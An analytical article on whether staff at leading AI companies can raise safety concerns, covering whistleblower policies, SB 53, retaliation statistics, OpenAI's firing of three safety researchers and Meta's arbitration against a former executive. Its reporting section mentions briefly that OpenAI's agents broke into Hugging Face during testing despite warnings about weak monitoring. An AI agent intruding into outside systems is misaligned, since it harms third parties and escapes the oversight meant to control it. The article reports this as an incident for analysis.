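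The Information, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's release of its whistleblower policy under the headline "OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic" and described it as following Anthropic's steps. Rivalry may have affected the release date, but it is unlikely to have produced the policy. Anthropic had published its own policy only about four weeks earlier, and OpenAI told the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) that it was already revising its policy when AIWI's findings arrived.

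SB 53's influence is easiest to see at Meta, which has published no whistleblower policy. In its 2026 survey answers, the company said it was developing a way for staff to report breaches of its AI safety framework and any "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses the same phrase. The law may soon give Meta's staff a better reporting channel, though the company may never publish the channel's rules.

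Google reported no change to its policy in a period that included the date SB 53 took effect. It may already have had a suitable reporting channel, or it may not have used enough computing power in training its models to count as a frontier developer under the law. Outsiders don't know how much it used. xAI has very likely become a large developer that must offer an anonymous reporting channel, because SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates. Outsiders can't check whether xAI offers one, because companies may give the required notices to staff privately.

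According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, made the same objection to SB 53. Companies that resisted the rules are unlikely to do much more than the rules require unless they face other pressure.

Illinois has adopted requirements like California's for an anonymous channel and monthly updates. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, while a trade association to which Google and Meta belong opposed it. Neither state requires companies to publish their whistleblower policies, so if Google, Meta or xAI publishes one, the cause is more likely to be staff, campaigners or the example of OpenAI and Anthropic than the law.

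## How to tell whether staff can speak in practice

A published policy shows what a company has promised to people who raise concerns, but not whether it keeps that promise. A policy works if managers act on reports, if the people who made them do as well afterwards as their colleagues, and if critics who leave can speak without punishment. Companies keep most of the evidence about reports to themselves, so the public mainly hears about dismissals for which the company and the employee give different reasons, and about people who resign and then criticise their former employer.

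### Reports and the people who make them

None of the leading AI companies publish the figures AIWI wants on how they handle reports about their AI work, so journalists and other outsiders usually don't hear about a successful report, such as an engineer's warning that leads a team to repeat a test.

Reports that fail are more likely to become public than reports that succeed. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar repeated this account, citing the New York Times, in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not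 mention the warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees, so they could apparently speak, but the executives heard them and kept going. A survey that asked staff only whether they felt able to raise concerns would have missed this failure. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. The company knew by then what to look for, which makes the monitors look better, but the replay suggests that the two employees had asked for something useful.

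It takes longer to find out what happens to staff who report concerns. A company could compare their pay, performance ratings and departures in the two years after they report with those of colleagues in similar jobs. If only five people report concerns and one leaves, the departure may be unrelated, so the company would need to combine several years of data before drawing conclusions.

### Why the retaliation figures give no rate

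People often cite two statistics in place of this missing evidence. AIWI wrote in December 2025 that 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 came from people who had reported internally first, close to the Supreme Court's figure of about 80% for 2016. It also wrote that such people account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented, though its other account puts the share at over 90%. AIWI gives both statistics second-hand, and both come from securities law, not from AI companies.

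The second figure means that 95% of the people who suffered retaliation had reported internally, not that 95% of internal reporters suffer retaliation. To work out the risk of retaliation, one would also need to know how many people reported internally and came to no harm. They have no reason to file a case, so no agency counts them.

Suppose 10,000 people report wrongdoing, 7,500 of them first report it inside the company, and those 7,500 account for 95% of retaliation cases. Their risk of retaliation still depends on the total number of cases.

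| Total retaliation cases | Risk for the 7,500 who started internally | Risk for the 2,500 who went straight to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3% (95 cases) | 0.2% (5 cases) |
| 1,000 | 12.7% (950 cases) | 2% (50 cases) |
| 5,000 | 63.3% (4,750 cases) | 10% (250 cases) |

The statistics fit every row equally well, but an employee would probably report internally if the top row were true and see a lawyer first if the bottom row were.

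In each row, internal reporters are about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who go straight to a regulator, but this probably overstates the difference. The relative risk is *s*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *s*)], where *s* is the share of retaliation cases that involve internal reporters and *p* is the share of all reporters who start internally. With *s* at 95% and *p* at 75%, this gives 6.3. But the 75% comes from people whose SEC cases succeeded, so it leaves out anyone who reported a problem to a manager, saw it fixed and never went to the SEC. The true *p* is probably higher. If it were 95%, the two groups would face the same risk.

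There is still reason to think that internal reporting is more dangerous, because a company cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about. The count of cases is also likely too low, because some people who suffer retaliation take severance pay and sign a general release instead of complaining. An employee can reasonably treat internal reporting as riskier without knowing how large the risk is.

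### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the intrusion.

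OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not publicly identified the information. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

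The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders on 8 October. They denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on the difficulty of monitoring the company's Astra model, and said they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also gave an account on X. The accounts in the table come from NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and other reports.

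| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him orally and gave no details | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it |

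Press reports gave further possible reasons for the firings. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The company suspected the researchers of passing model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

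All these reasons could be true at once, since OpenAI alleged a pattern of violations. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the disappearing messages to show whether a chat contained secrets, because both leakers and people who just like privacy use that setting. OpenAI had also let researchers from Redwood and METR examine internal records for six days after the intrusion, though permission for that review would not automatically have covered private chats.

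The researchers' own accounts support OpenAI on some points. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Wang accepts that she opened an executive's email, but says she did so by accident and reported it within minutes. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so he did share some material, and OpenAI may have disagreed with him about what was sensitive. OpenAI also has a fair reason for not publishing the details, since doing so might reveal the information it wants to protect.

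That reason does not explain why OpenAI told the researchers themselves so little. Korbak says that OpenAI put nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. OpenAI could have done so privately, and each researcher could then have answered a specific charge. The charges may still be true, but because OpenAI has been vague about them, outsiders have little reason to prefer its account.

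Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly sharing it. They note that on 12 September Altman endorsed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and that OpenAI signed a White House accord on auditing two days before the firings. Their argument goes a little too far, because a company can welcome evaluators and still decide which employee gives them what. The better criticism is that staff cannot tell what the company allows them to share.

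Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. No public reply from OpenAI is known.

The law probably does not protect what OpenAI accuses the three fired employees of doing. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably should not be one. He added that this did not make the firings right. The employees could still argue that OpenAI really fired them for objections they had raised internally, but they would need to identify a report that the law protects, and general advocacy of monitoring might not count.

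### Confidentiality rules as a substitute for non-disparagement clauses

Within days of their dismissal, the three criticised OpenAI by name, which many people who left before May 2024 had promised never to do. Removing the non-disparagement clause therefore seems to have made a difference. But OpenAI kept its confidentiality rules, as nearly every company does, and these can also silence staff.

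Critics still have to leave out their evidence, so readers hear that a company is reckless without hearing about the test it skipped, and may reasonably be unconvinced. Casey Newton's doubts about the Right to Warn letter are an early example. The company, however, can publish its own information whenever it likes. OpenAI could announce that its new monitors caught the Hugging Face breach in a replay, but the two employees who had warned about monitoring would have risked their jobs by announcing the same thing.

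A company can also punish a current employee for breaking a confidentiality rule more quickly than it can enforce a non-disparagement clause against someone who has left. Enforcing the clause means suing, going to arbitration or interfering with the person's equity, any of which can embarrass the company. A current employee who works at will can be fired, immediately losing their salary and any unvested equity, and would then have to start any lawsuit themselves.

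Broad rules also mean that almost everyone breaks one at some point. An employee forwards a document to the wrong colleague, keeps access to an inbox after a project ends, or mentions an unpublished result over dinner. If a company ignores such lapses until the person criticizes it, the rule works as a penalty for criticism even though nobody wrote it for that purpose. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this to Wang, but the lapse she describes is the kind that would allow it.

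Companies can also restrict speech through approval procedures. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. When a company refuses a researcher permission to publish, the public never sees the paper, though the researcher may not have broken a rule or received a threat.

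AI companies do have secrets worth protecting. In October 2026 prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer, who has pleaded not guilty, of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Free Press Journal places the arrest before the three dismissals, but it came about a week after them, so it cannot have prompted them. It does show why a company might take leaks seriously. The difficulty is to protect the secrets without frightening the people whose work involves outsiders, and a company could make a start with a written assurance:

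> You may discuss anything within the agreed scope of an outside evaluation with the evaluators we name. If we think you have shared too much, we will tell you in writing what you shared and when. Someone outside your management chain will decide whether you made an honest mistake, and we will not dismiss you for one.

In a confidentiality dispute, a reader can ask whether the company already had the rule it says the employee broke, whether it gave the employee written reasons, and how it treated others who did the same thing.

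### Why outsiders can rarely prove retaliation

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the case, said she had opposed an "adult mode". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company will notice the firing.

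People usually cite timing as evidence of retaliation: an employee raised a concern and was dismissed soon after. This evidence is weaker for safety staff than for others. Raising concerns is their job, so when a company dismisses one of them for any reason, it will usually have heard a concern from them recently. The timing is much stronger evidence when an accountant reports fraud once in ten years and loses the job two weeks later.

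The better evidence is inside the company. To judge the January case, an outsider would need to know what the man's complaint said, who investigated it, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against employees who had not clashed with management. OpenAI can hardly publish one employee's complaint about another. Retaliation and misconduct may also both have played a part, if managers had a real complaint and were readier to act on it because she was in their way. The useful question is therefore whether the company would have dismissed her if she had not objected.

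SB 53 requires the company to answer that question once a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The law was already in force that January, but concerns about children using an adult product would rarely involve a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. She would more likely have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires reasonable cause to believe that the launch broke a law.

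Investigators' questions can also indicate whether staff can speak freely. According to Mowshowitz, Leopold Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI questioned him at length about his views on safety and about the superalignment team's "loyalty" before firing him in 2024. Such questions have little to do with whether someone leaked a document, though the only account of the questioning is his own.

A lawsuit is the main way to test competing statements, because each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. In June 2026 a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in a California state court. He claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. His bias claims may be the most useful in court, because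 discrimination can be illegal, while an unsafe chatbot often breaks no law.

The complaint contains only one side's allegations, and no answer from xAI or court ruling is publicly known. Companies often settle employment claims on confidential terms, in which case the emails would stay private. The filing of the suit doesn't show whether xAI's stated reason for the dismissal was true, but a ruling on that reason could.

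### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta is openly enforcing the non-disparagement terms of a severance agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams signed after leaving the company, so its motive for acting against her is clear. In her memoir, *Careless People*, she made allegations about Meta's effect on teenagers and its work with the Chinese government on censorship tools. Meta took her to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge, and won an interim ruling that bars her from talking about the book.

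Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) summarises a Guardian report of 27 November on Wynn-Williams, who is suing Meta over the restrictions on what she can say. Meta replies that her book contains several false claims and that the lawsuit is a ploy to sell more copies. After taking legal advice, she sat in silence on stage at the Hay literary festival. Transformer describes a similar event a year ago at the Barbican in London, where she stopped talking whenever the conversation turned to Facebook. A formally temporary order has therefore kept her quiet for at least a year.

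Meta may be right that parts of the book are false, but it can enforce the agreement without proving this. If it sued her for defamation instead, the truth of her claims would be central. Enforcing the agreement gives readers no public test of either side's account.

Her case is good evidence of what Meta will do to a former executive with a widely read book. It is weaker evidence about Meta's AI researchers, since she worked on policy and was not warning about an AI model, but they can still see how an old agreement might be used against them. In her Orwell lecture in November, she said that the technology industry "has learned to buy silence by contract" and asked for protection for AI insiders. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised that non-disclosure agreements will no longer silence victims of crime or workplace harassment. As he described it, the change would not help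 a researcher who is worried about a dangerous model but is not a victim of either.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US would bar clauses that commit an employee in advance to arbitration, so that a retaliation claim could go to a public court.

### People who left and criticised openly

Several people resigned from leading AI companies in 2026 and criticised them without any reported punishment. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could be catastrophic. NPR reports that the Hugging Face intrusion contributed to his decision and that his warning drew lawmakers' attention. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after Google agreed to supply AI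 to the Pentagon, and has since criticised its leaders by name.

Robinson's case is the most useful for judging OpenAI. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers still threatened the equity of departing staff. Robinson, who had a senior job and knew how the company wrote up its safety tests, publicly attacked its culture. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. By answering his argument, the company behaved much as the Right to Warn signatories had asked.

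Coxon had less to lose because he left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. His case shows that a recent recruit can leave Anthropic and speak, but an employee with several years of vested equity would be a harder test.

By his own account, Turner wrote to Google's most senior executives while he worked there, argued against military contracts in a large internal channel and gathered about 250 signatures for a petition. Google let him do all this, then signed the Pentagon deal anyway. After he left, he chose not to quote private conversations without permission, and said this meant leaving out material that would have supported his case. He presents this as a matter of conscience, but readers still have to take his word for what happened, as they would if he were bound by a confidentiality agreement. He also seems to have worked in California, while the reported lifetime clauses are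 in British contracts, so he may never have signed one. Sofia Liguori had signed one and spoke despite it, which shows her courage more than it shows that Google tolerates such speech.

Open critics are easier to count than people who stayed quiet. A researcher who leaves and says nothing may be content, bored with the subject, bound by a contract or worried about the next job. The number of critics also needs to be compared with the number of people who left, since ten critics among twelve leavers is different evidence from ten among five hundred. A journalist or non-profit could better estimate how many people were kept from speaking by contacting everyone who left a company's safety teams in a given year and asking each, with a promise of anonymity, whether anything had stopped them.

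Current staff have also spoken as a group. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, an idea for which the fired researchers credit Wang with coining the word "pacing", according to NPR. There are no reports of mass punishment of the signatories, so if OpenAI did fire Wang for her views, it singled her out from a large group. But signing the letter revealed nothing confidential, and a company would find it hard to dismiss hundreds of people whose skills its rivals want. An employee who disclosed an unpublished test result alone would have neither protection.

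A company can also punish critics long after they speak. A critic who still holds equity may seem safe until the next tender offer, when the company could restrict their sale. Finding out whether Robinson and others like him spoke without being punished would require asking them again after that sale, including whether they could sell on the same terms as everyone else.
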